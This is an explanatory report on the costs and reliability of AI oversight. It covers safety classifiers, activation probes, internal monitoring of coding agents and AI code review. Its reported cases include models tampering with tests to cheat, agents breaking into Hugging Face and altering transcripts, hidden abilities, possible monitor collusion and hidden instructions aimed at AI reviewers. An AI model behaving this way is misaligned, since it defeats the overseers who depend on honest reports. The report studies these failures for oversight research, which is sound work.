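Most work in the model produces something a person can check, such as code or a contract. An overseer instead produces a verdict, for example that a transcript contains nothing dangerous. Automating oversight can increase the capacity for checking, but it can also produce more verdicts that people have to check.

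The formula for the cost to verify helps to separate these cases. When the online shop's monitor flags a transcript, a person can often open it and find out within minutes whether the flag was right, but if the monitor clears a transcript by mistake, the error may stay hidden for months. The monitor's flags therefore belong in the Safe Industrial Zone, while its clearances are closer to the Runaway Risk Zone. Yet most of the saving comes from the clearances. The developer can shorten the delay by planting transcripts with known problems and counting how many the monitor misses.

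In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) study what happens when AI companies automate their own research and development. They define oversight of a process as understanding it and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Their concept of an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets, offers a way to think about the overall effect. Hiring experts and building tools raises a company's capacity for oversight, but the gap shrinks only if the company uses them.

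| What automation changes | How this could narrow the gap | How this could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | AI does routine work, so people have more time for oversight | Companies employ fewer researchers, so fewer people can do oversight |
| Understanding | AI leaves detailed logs that are easier to audit than human work | People lose hands-on knowledge, or cannot follow the AI's results |
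| Amount of checking | AI helps to build better oversight tools, and can watch other AI continuously | AI produces more code, experiments and decisions that need review |
| Errors | More capable AI may make fewer errors than people | AI may make more errors, or ones that people find harder to notice |
| Pace of progress | Better oversight tools arrive sooner | People decide in a hurry, and each decision has larger consequences |

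Chan and colleagues do not estimate the size of these effects, so the table does not show which side is larger. They add that researchers may spend the time they save on making AI more capable, which would create more to oversee. But the table also includes a point that Catalini and colleagues give little weight, which is that AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than human employees, who do not write down every step and would object to constant surveillance. A developer that replaces human work with AI work could therefore end up with a smaller oversight gap, if it reads the agents' records or has a reliable way of reading them.

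### How well the view holds up

Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. They did not fit their model to data or estimate how fast either cost is changing. The widening gap follows largely from their assumption that computing can grow without limit while human expertise can't. Their evidence is consistent with a widening gap but doesn't measure it. For example, they cite two findings that don't measure the cost of checking: AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, and Google's DORA reports on software teams link greater AI use with less stable releases.

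In the newsletter *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) took the paper's main argument seriously but suspected that much of its economic theory was there for show. Clark also thought parts of the paper read like AI-generated text, but admitted there was no way to know. The acknowledgements do thank four chatbots. The lack of estimates matters more than how the paper was written, because without estimates the equations mostly restate the argument in symbols.

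The claim that verification depends on people is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only as long as nobody can reduce it to a measurement. Once a program can do the check, as with a software test, they reclassify it as ordinary execution. Each of the program-checked test environments that Hobbhahn wants would therefore move another task out of "verification". Developers cannot use the model to estimate how much oversight work will be left for people after that, which is what they need to know.

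Another objection is that AI can do the checking itself. The model allows for this, since the firm pays for a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and AI checks get cheaper as computing grows. Catalini and colleagues answer that such checks create false confidence. Two AI models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the checker accepts what the first model got wrong.

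Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 1,000 jobs wrong, and a checker missed 10% of errors when its developer tested it. The firm expects one bad job per thousand to get through. But the checker tends to miss the same kinds of errors that the agent makes, so it misses 60% of them and six bad jobs get through, which is still fewer than the ten without a checker. If the firm trusts its estimate and expands from 1,000 jobs a day to 10,000, it expects ten bad jobs a day, the same as before it had a checker, but gets 60.

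Catalini and colleagues are probably right that shared errors make AI checks less reliable than they look, but how much less is unknown. In their model, AI checking narrows the measured gap but multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from human intentions for a given gap. Their conclusion depends on the size of this multiplier, which they assume is much larger than 1 but do not estimate. If AI checking halves the measured gap, a multiplier of 3 makes the drift 50% faster than before, while a multiplier of 1.5 makes it 25% slower.

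One of the experiments cited for this view also supports the other side, because it shows AI finding an important problem by checking other AI. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that AI models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. They caught the cheating by using a second model to read the first one's chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem.

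Catalini and colleagues still advise firms to use AI for some checking, with models of different origins, which should share fewer errors. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini accepted that checking tools can create new risks that also need checking. He recommended tools that condense an agent's behaviour into a few signals a person can audit, much as cockpit instruments do for a pilot. He also called for records of failures and near misses, and for rules that make firms pay for the risks they create.

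This answer is sensible, but it weakens the original claim. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. But in the paper's own formula, better tools can reduce the cost of checking, and its closing advice allows that AI may inevitably end up checking AI, within institutions that people build. The narrower claim that somebody needs good grounds for trusting the checker still holds. Those grounds can come from known outcomes or human judgement, but not from a second model's agreement alone.

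### Questions in dispute

Hobbhahn and Carlsmith look first at whether AI can do a task and whether anyone can score the result, while Catalini and colleagues look at who can afford to take responsibility for it. The two approaches lead to different expectations on at least five questions that evidence could help answer.

One question is whether high volume outweighs every other factor. Higher volume spreads the set-up cost over more transcripts, but it also produces more verdicts that nobody has checked. A developer could track the full cost per transcript as volume grows, including the time people spend on flags and the losses from misses discovered later. If that cost keeps falling, volume is a good guide to what developers should automate first. If it levels off or rises, checking has become a larger expense than set-up.

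People also disagree about whether AI review relieves human reviewers, and some already argue that human code review is no longer worth the effort. An AI reviewer might remove faults before a person looks, or it might add comments that the person then has to read. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time, including the time they spend reviewing AI output. They also propose recording how much review each piece of AI work received and which defects turned up later. Both kinds of record are needed because reviewers can save time by reading carelessly. AI review relieves reviewers if human hours fall and later defects do not rise, preferably as shown in a trial that assigns AI review at random.

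Automated testers can hold far more conversations with a model than people can, but that doesn't necessarily make their tests valid. All the conversations may miss the same situation, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The best evidence would come from comparing the problems that testers found before release with those that users ran into afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest another experiment, in which researchers tell a model to sabotage work in a copy of the company's own systems and count how many attempts the overseers catch. This measures how well the overseers detect sabotage, but not whether the model would attempt it unprompted.

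A good automatic score is probably enough for some tasks and not for others. To test a task, researchers could let an AI system improve its score for some time, then ask experts who have not seen the score to judge a sample of the work. The score is a reasonable substitute for expert judgment on that task if the experts' ratings rise along with it. If the ratings stay flat while the score climbs, the system has learned to raise its score without improving the work.

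To find out whether checking can itself become cheap, researchers would need to measure AI checkers' cost per verdict and miss rate on cases with known answers. They should test checkers built on the same model as the agent and checkers from other developers, and record how often agent and checker fail on the same case. Catalini and colleagues' assumed multiplier could then be replaced with a measured one. The result would still depend on how closely the known cases resemble problems that nobody has found yet, and there may be few real examples of rare and serious failures to compare them with.

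## Monitoring and the effect of high volume

Developers repeat monitoring more often than any other oversight task. They ask the same question about every conversation a model has or every job an agent completes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an investigation of security incidents at Anthropic that involved 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 40 million hours, or a year's work for 20,000 people.

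At such volumes, the set-up cost per item is close to zero. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day (an exchange is a user's message and the model's reply), the hypothetical transcript reader would cost $500,000 a day to run at 5 cents per exchange. The running cost would exceed the $200,000 set-up cost within ten hours. Spread over a year, the set-up cost would add less than a hundredth of a cent per exchange.

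High volume also changes the human side of the cost rule. Paying people $10 to read each exchange would cost $100 million a day, which no developer would consider. Without a monitor, people would realistically read only a small sample. A monitor that misses a lot can still improve on that, provided the developer doesn't relax other precautions because of it.

### What a monitor costs to run

Suppliers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of monitoring one transcript, which in simplified form is:

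running cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

Prices differ roughly tenfold between small and large models, and the monitor's design determines how many tokens it reads. Suppose an agent's transcript has 100 messages of equal length. A monitor that checks each message once, on its own, reads 100 messages. One that rereads the whole transcript after every new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, about fifty times as many, unless the developer can store and reuse the earlier computation.

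Whether a small model is good enough depends on the threat. The benchmark scores monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. When a user spread a harmful project over many messages, monitors that read the messages in sequence scored at least 0.90, even with a model of 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For instructions planted in material that an agent reads, like the one in the online shop's customer complaint, the better of two such monitors scored 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model but only 0.81 with the 2-billion one. A developer who chose the cheapest monitor based on the first result would be poorly protected against planted instructions.

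### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

The best public record of falling costs comes from Anthropic's *classifiers*, models that run alongside Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. The first generation had one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's reply. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this pair cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

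Some harmful replies look harmless to a classifier that reads only the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a single classifier that reads both the request and the reply. Human testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often, but it needed about 50% more computing than the first generation.

To reduce the cost, they built a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, cites 2001 work on detecting objects in images, in which a cheap first layer rejected most of the negative examples.

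An earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a system:

cost of cascade = cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, spending divides as follows.

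| Stage | Cost per exchange checked | Share of traffic checked | Average cost per exchange | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 100% | 0.333 | 77% |
| Second | 1 | 10% | 0.100 | 23% |
| Both | | | 0.433 | 100% |

The complete system used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier that read whole exchanges. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because newer models and better engineering had already cut the second stage's computing by a factor of three. The cascade's own contribution is a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the table implies.

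The split also explains what Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did next. Escalating nothing would have cut spending by only 23%, so any large saving had to come from the first stage, which ran on everything.

### Reading the model's own activations

They replaced the first stage with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

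p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. In use, the probe keeps a running average over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word does not trigger a flag.

Probes add little computation because they reuse internal activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

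In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the average cost per exchange in the table above should fall from 0.433 to about 0.055. This eightfold drop matches the reported reduction. Compared with the single classifier for whole exchanges, the reduction was more than 40-fold.

| System | Computing (first generation = 100) | Approximate addition to computing costs | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
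|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 23.7% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 36% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The percentages in the third column are Anthropic's 23.7% scaled by the relative figures. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to its Claude Opus 4 model.

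The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, which compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system. In the later paper's own comparison, a first-generation system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The final rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, between December 2025 and January 2026.

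Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. If the system had been as weak as the first generation, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The savings are therefore unlikely to have badly weakened the system, but one find is too few to show that the cheapest version is also the strongest.

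All that testing is part of the set-up cost, and high volume makes it affordable. At 10 million exchanges a day, 1,736 hours spread over one month comes to a fiftieth of a second of human work per exchange. Anthropic would have to repeat some of the work for each new model, because a probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be reused on another.

A cascade also has a weakness that a single classifier does not, because harmful exchanges cleared by the cheap first stage never reach the expensive second stage. Suppose the first stage catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives. Together they catch 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 90%. Cunningham and colleagues found in their earlier study that a cascade could slightly outperform its stronger classifier used alone, because the two made different mistakes and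 the first stage removed some of the second's false alarms. But they warned that this advantage might disappear when attackers look for ways past the first stage.

Probes let developers check the same traffic for many things at little extra cost. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers at once on a model's activations while keeping 97% to 98% of the model's normal speed. However, the classifiers averaged only about 80% accuracy across 24 test tasks. That may be enough for a first filter, but a developer could not send every flag to a person.

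### The price of supervising a training run

Training a model can need as much supervision as running it as a public service. In reinforcement learning, a model makes millions of attempts at a task, and something has to score each one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct or withdraw its own false statements. They work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models and sells tools for doing so.

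A program can't score such corrections by itself because somebody has to check the facts. The researchers estimated that a large AI grader with web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps of training. They spent about $3,818 by using probes on the model's activations instead. Each step used 32,768 scored attempts, or 9.83 million over the 300 steps. The large grader would have cost 3.5 cents per attempt, 90 times as much as the probes, which cost about 0.04 cents.

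The comparison is slightly too favourable to the probes. Prasad and colleagues trained them to imitate Gemini's judgements, so they still needed the expensive grader, and the $3,818 covers only the scoring during training. This matters less the longer the training runs, because the fixed cost of Gemini's judgements is spread over a higher volume of scoring.

Accuracy is the greater concern. The trained model and its probes together left 58% fewer false statements than the original model, but the probes found only 56% to 61% of false statements. About 85% to 88% of their flags were correct. These results are good for reducing ordinary errors, but a developer looking for rare and dangerous behaviour could not accept missing about two cases in five.

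A model scored by a monitor may also learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving better. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found that this worked in their experiment but accept that longer training might change the result.

### Why OpenAI used its strongest model

OpenAI took the opposite approach with the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026 it was monitoring 99.9% of this traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for human review, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real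 session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Monitoring of this kind is expensive. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company's new safety monitoring increased its computing by about 20%. The overhead of Anthropic's final classifier system is about 1%, although the two companies may not be measuring against the same base.

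Companies have good reasons to pay more to monitor internal agents. Tens of millions of sessions in five months is a few hundred thousand a day, far fewer than a popular chatbot handles. An internal agent may also have access to valuable code and to the systems that train the next model. If the stronger monitor costs 50 cents more per session and each serious miss costs $10 million, the extra spending pays for itself if the monitor catches one more serious case in every 20 million sessions.

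Deciding what to flag is also harder with a coding agent. Anthropic's classifiers detect help with a few kinds of weapons, and written rules can define most of what is forbidden. A coding agent might misbehave in ways that nobody has listed, so there may be no examples to train a probe on. A strong general model can at least flag behavior that looks wrong.

A critic objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to watch itself. If that model began to scheme against the company, it might not report its own copies. The OpenAI researcher who had described the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure such collusion. He still thought that the strongest models made the best monitors for now, because the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came mainly from excessive focus on completing the task. He added that several monitors, including older models, checked every session.

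This is a reasonable answer for the failures OpenAI had observed. An agent that breaks a rule because it is too eager to finish has no reason to expect help from the monitor, and a capable monitor will understand the violation better than a weak one. The answer is weaker against the objection itself, because OpenAI's evidence that its models were not scheming came largely from the monitor whose honesty was in question. Older models help reduce this circularity, but they may also miss more and share some of the newer model's blind spots.

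Another critic asked how OpenAI knew that the monitor would catch an agent trying to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion and its chain of thought would probably reveal the plan, since current models seemed unable to control what they wrote there. He also said that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

Later events have made that reply less reassuring. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on a test. Goodfire reports that models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and that newer models seem better at controlling their chain of thought. Goodfire also found that its probes detected cheating that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire sells this kind of technology, but its finding agrees with Anthropic's finding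 that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers.

OpenAI has since added probes of its own. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end. The two companies' designs are now more alike than they were in March.

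### How many cases reach people

Once computing is cheap, human review can become the largest expense. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is the share of exchanges that the system refused automatically, so nobody had to read them. If a developer instead sent that share to human reviewers, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would give them 5,000 cases daily. At five minutes each, those cases would take about 417 hours, enough to fill eight-hour days for 52 people.

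| Share of exchanges sent to people | Where the percentage comes from | Cases a day | Hours a day at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Refusals by Anthropic's final system | 5,000 | 417 |
| 0.38% | Refusals by Anthropic's original system | 38,000 | 3,167 |
| 5.5% | Traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates | 550,000 | 45,833 |

If each reading costs $10, as in the invented example, the 5,000 cases cost $50,000 a day, or half a cent for every exchange on the service. Making the probe even cheaper would save almost nothing by comparison. Halving the number of false alarms would save nearly $25,000 a day if most of the flags were false. As the table also shows, a second model has to screen the probe's flags, because reviewing them all by hand would take a staff of more than 5,700.

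A reviewer may need only five minutes to check a short exchange, but an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens. If each flagged case took an hour, reviewing 5,000 cases in an eight-hour day would require 625 people. Adding monitors also increases the load. If a developer ran 1,000 classifiers and each independently flagged a random 0.05% of traffic, about 39% of all exchanges would receive at least one flag. Running those classifiers might cost almost nothing, but they would produce far too many flags to review.

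A less sensitive monitor would reduce the load but catch less bad behaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. At 10 million transcripts a day, that setting would produce about 500,000 false alarms daily. They concluded that the models were very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suitable where it is important to catch almost every case.

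### Why few alerts do not show few misses

OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions could mean that its agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of the misbehaviour. The number of alerts alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges contain a real problem. Two monitors each flag 5,000 exchanges, so they create the same amount of work for reviewers. The first catches 800 of the problems and misses 200, while the second catches 100 and misses 900. Reviewers will notice that most of the second monitor's flags are false, but they would see the same thing if the monitor were excellent and there were only 100 problems to find.

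OpenAI had some evidence about how often the monitor missed cases, since it flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. This is better evidence than a count of alerts, but employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions from the monitor might well hide them from its user too.

High test scores can also mislead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work in which a probe with an almost perfect AUC of 0.998 was not necessarily identifying malicious content. A probe may learn an incidental feature that separates the good and bad examples in the test, such as their style or source, and fail when that feature is absent.

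*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that only 75% to 94% of one stream of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, so a monitor couldn't catch anything in the rest.

The direct way to look for misses is to have people read a random sample of what the monitor cleared, but this takes a lot of reviewer time when problems are rare. The better monitor in the example misses 200 problems among nearly 10 million cleared exchanges, or about one in 50,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 exchanges. At five minutes each, that is 12,500 hours, or a month's work for the 52 people already fully occupied with the flags.

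## Code review and the work left to people

Code review comes up less often than monitoring, but each case takes a person longer. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) puts the time spent on it at 10% to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. When an AI agent has written the code, the review is also a check on the agent, often the last before the code goes live. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software companies and open-source projects, where reviewers are looking for honest mistakes.

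### What review is for

Suppose the online shop's agent submits a pull request that lets customers save several delivery addresses. The reviewer looks for defects, such as showing one customer's addresses to another. The reviewer also judges the design and intent, for example whether the shop already has code that does this and whether anyone asked for the feature. Reading the change spreads knowledge of the software, so more than one person can repair it later. Whoever approves the change also accepts some responsibility for it.

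AI has taken over much of the search for defects but little of the other work in code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what a change was for, discussed its tests and explained how the project worked. At least 85% of the conversations opened by an AI reviewer ended after that first comment.

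Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Ignoring a program is easier than ignoring a colleague, so the gap doesn't prove that the AI suggestions were worse. AI reviewers have also improved a good deal since November 2025.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. It traced each of 1,000 bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects to the pull request that introduced it. AI agents then reviewed those pull requests without being told that they contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

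| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught before merging | Found, of bugs that people caught only afterwards | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs in the test and missed the other half, so Yang and colleagues put their score at 50%. Averaged over both halves, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. People and the best agent together found 82.1%, which is all of the bugs that reviewers had caught plus 64.2% of those they had missed. The combined figure shows that agents find many bugs that people overlook, but it can't show how many bugs both miss, because the test can't include a bug that nobody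 has ever found.

The agents did worse on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases at one company, with scores up to 25.5% lower. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with only 22.8% in the private code, where finding the rest took knowledge of the wider system. An AI developer's own code is probably more like the private code than the open-source code. People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

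For AI oversight, the most important limit is that the bugs were ordinary mistakes. An agent deliberately adding a weakness to the code would try to make it look harmless, so the 71.9% figure is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch it.

### What an AI review costs

The computing for each review costs only $2.97, but somebody has to read the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, or about 1,200 words in total. Reading them takes about five minutes, which costs $12.50 at $150 an hour, about four times the cost of producing them. Deciding whether each comment is right takes longer. Yang and colleagues measured only whether the agents found the known bug, so their results don't show how many of the other comments were false alarms.

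Anthropic sells a more thorough and more expensive review, which it describes in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026). Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, then a verification step removes false alarms and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which would pay for six to ten minutes of human time at the same hourly rate. Anthropic's documentation still gave that average in late October 2026. Anthropic charges for each run, so a team that requests a new review after each of five revisions would pay $75 to $125.

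The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. At $20 per review, each additional pull request with such a comment costs about $53. Whether this is good value depends on what the comments prevented, which Anthropic did not report. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure excludes any wrong comments they ignored without marking.

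The service never approves pull requests, so a person still has to, and the human cost *h* remains in the cost rule. The service pays for itself only if it saves the reviewer more than six to ten minutes or prevents enough damage to make up the difference.

Running costs also depend on the state of the code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. They compared token use against the code's CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code is complicated, deeply nested or repetitive. Across three language models, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. This implies that typical healthy code, which scores 9.7, takes 22% to 35% fewer tokens than typical unhealthy code, which scores 2.8.

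On a $20 review, that would save $4 to $7, about the cost of two to three minutes of human time. One of the study's researchers works for CodeScene, which produces the score. The study doesn't show that tidying code would bring the saving, because the researchers did not change any code to see what happened, and the association disappeared once they adjusted for file size. Large files may take more tokens to read. If file size is the cause, AI reviewers may be making later reviews slightly more expensive, because Zhong and colleagues found that the AI suggestions developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than human suggestions did.

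### The case for ending human review

Some organisations already disagree about whether people should review code. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while the Debian operating system project requires human review of every change. Monperrus gives the fullest argument for StrongDM's position. He draws on earlier research, not new data, to make three claims.

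Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. They can look for defects, enforce style, and spread knowledge by writing explanations whenever someone needs one. His second claim is that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end. Reviewers can't keep up, so they approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, and review causes delay without giving the company much assurance. Third, he argues that as agents catch more bugs, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. Eventually the remaining bugs aren't worth paying a person to find, and he believes this is already true of routine changes.

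He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code that a named person must answer for. His proposal therefore resembles the cascades used in monitoring, with people as the last stage.

Some evidence supports the second claim. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have learned which changes they can trust. Yu and colleagues checked that the pull requests had not become smaller, but their quality may have improved.

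Monperrus does not quantify the third claim, but results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough test. Suppose a human review takes half an hour and costs $75, and one pull request in ten contains a bug that the reviewer would catch. Without AI, the company pays $750 for each bug caught. If an agent reviews the code first and removes 80% of those bugs, one pull request in fifty still contains one, and the human review costs $3,750 per bug caught.

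That is too much for a misplaced button on the shop's website, but cheap for a fault that exposes every customer's address or one in the system that restricts what an AI agent may do. The argument therefore holds for routine code with limited consequences, as Monperrus says, but fails for most code on which AI safety depends. The calculation also leaves out design, knowledge and responsibility, so it understates what the company loses when people stop reading the code.

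Monperrus acknowledges that two models may share blind spots, so he recommends several different reviewers that must agree. He also accepts that an author can hide instructions to the AI reviewer inside the code, and that no known defence fully solves this problem. In AI oversight, the author may be the agent that the review is supposed to check.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta already uses a limited version of this scheme. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a person. It first excludes sensitive kinds of code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the change. If any stage finds a problem, the change goes to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than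 331,000.

The changes RADAR handled caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers later reversed them a third as often. RADAR handles only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause only 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about a fourteenth of the flagged group's even if nobody reviewed anything.

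Selection could therefore account for much of the difference. Still, the results show that a large company can pick out hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause incidents and spare people most of the work of reviewing them. They don't show how RADAR would perform on the changes it passes to people, which are also likely to take the longest to review.

### Why people can end up with more to check

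Cheaper review does not necessarily mean less human work, because AI also increases the amount of code. The time people spend can be written as

human time = pull requests × (share that people read × minutes per reading + minutes spent on AI comments)

Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of 50 hours. An AI reviewer halves the reading time to 15 minutes but adds three minutes of comments to deal with. If the number of pull requests stays the same, the work falls to 30 hours. If it rises by two-thirds, the team saves no time, and if it triples, the team needs 90 hours. To stay at 50 hours with three times as many pull requests, people would have to leave more than half of them unread, assuming they still dealt with the AI's comments on all of them.

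*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a mid-sized software firm, where the chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer doubled after ten months. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

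The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The lower share does not by itself mean that people did less. The table converts the percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the order.

| | Before the order | At the end of the study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
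| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| – with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| – approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, although most of the increase was approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median length of a pull request rose from 35 changed lines to 61. The load per reviewer doubled when counting every pull request, including those that no person reviewed, but rose about 1.6-fold when counting only those that a person did review.

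AI-written code may also take longer to review. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, and received about 9% more human comments. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code, although He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision.

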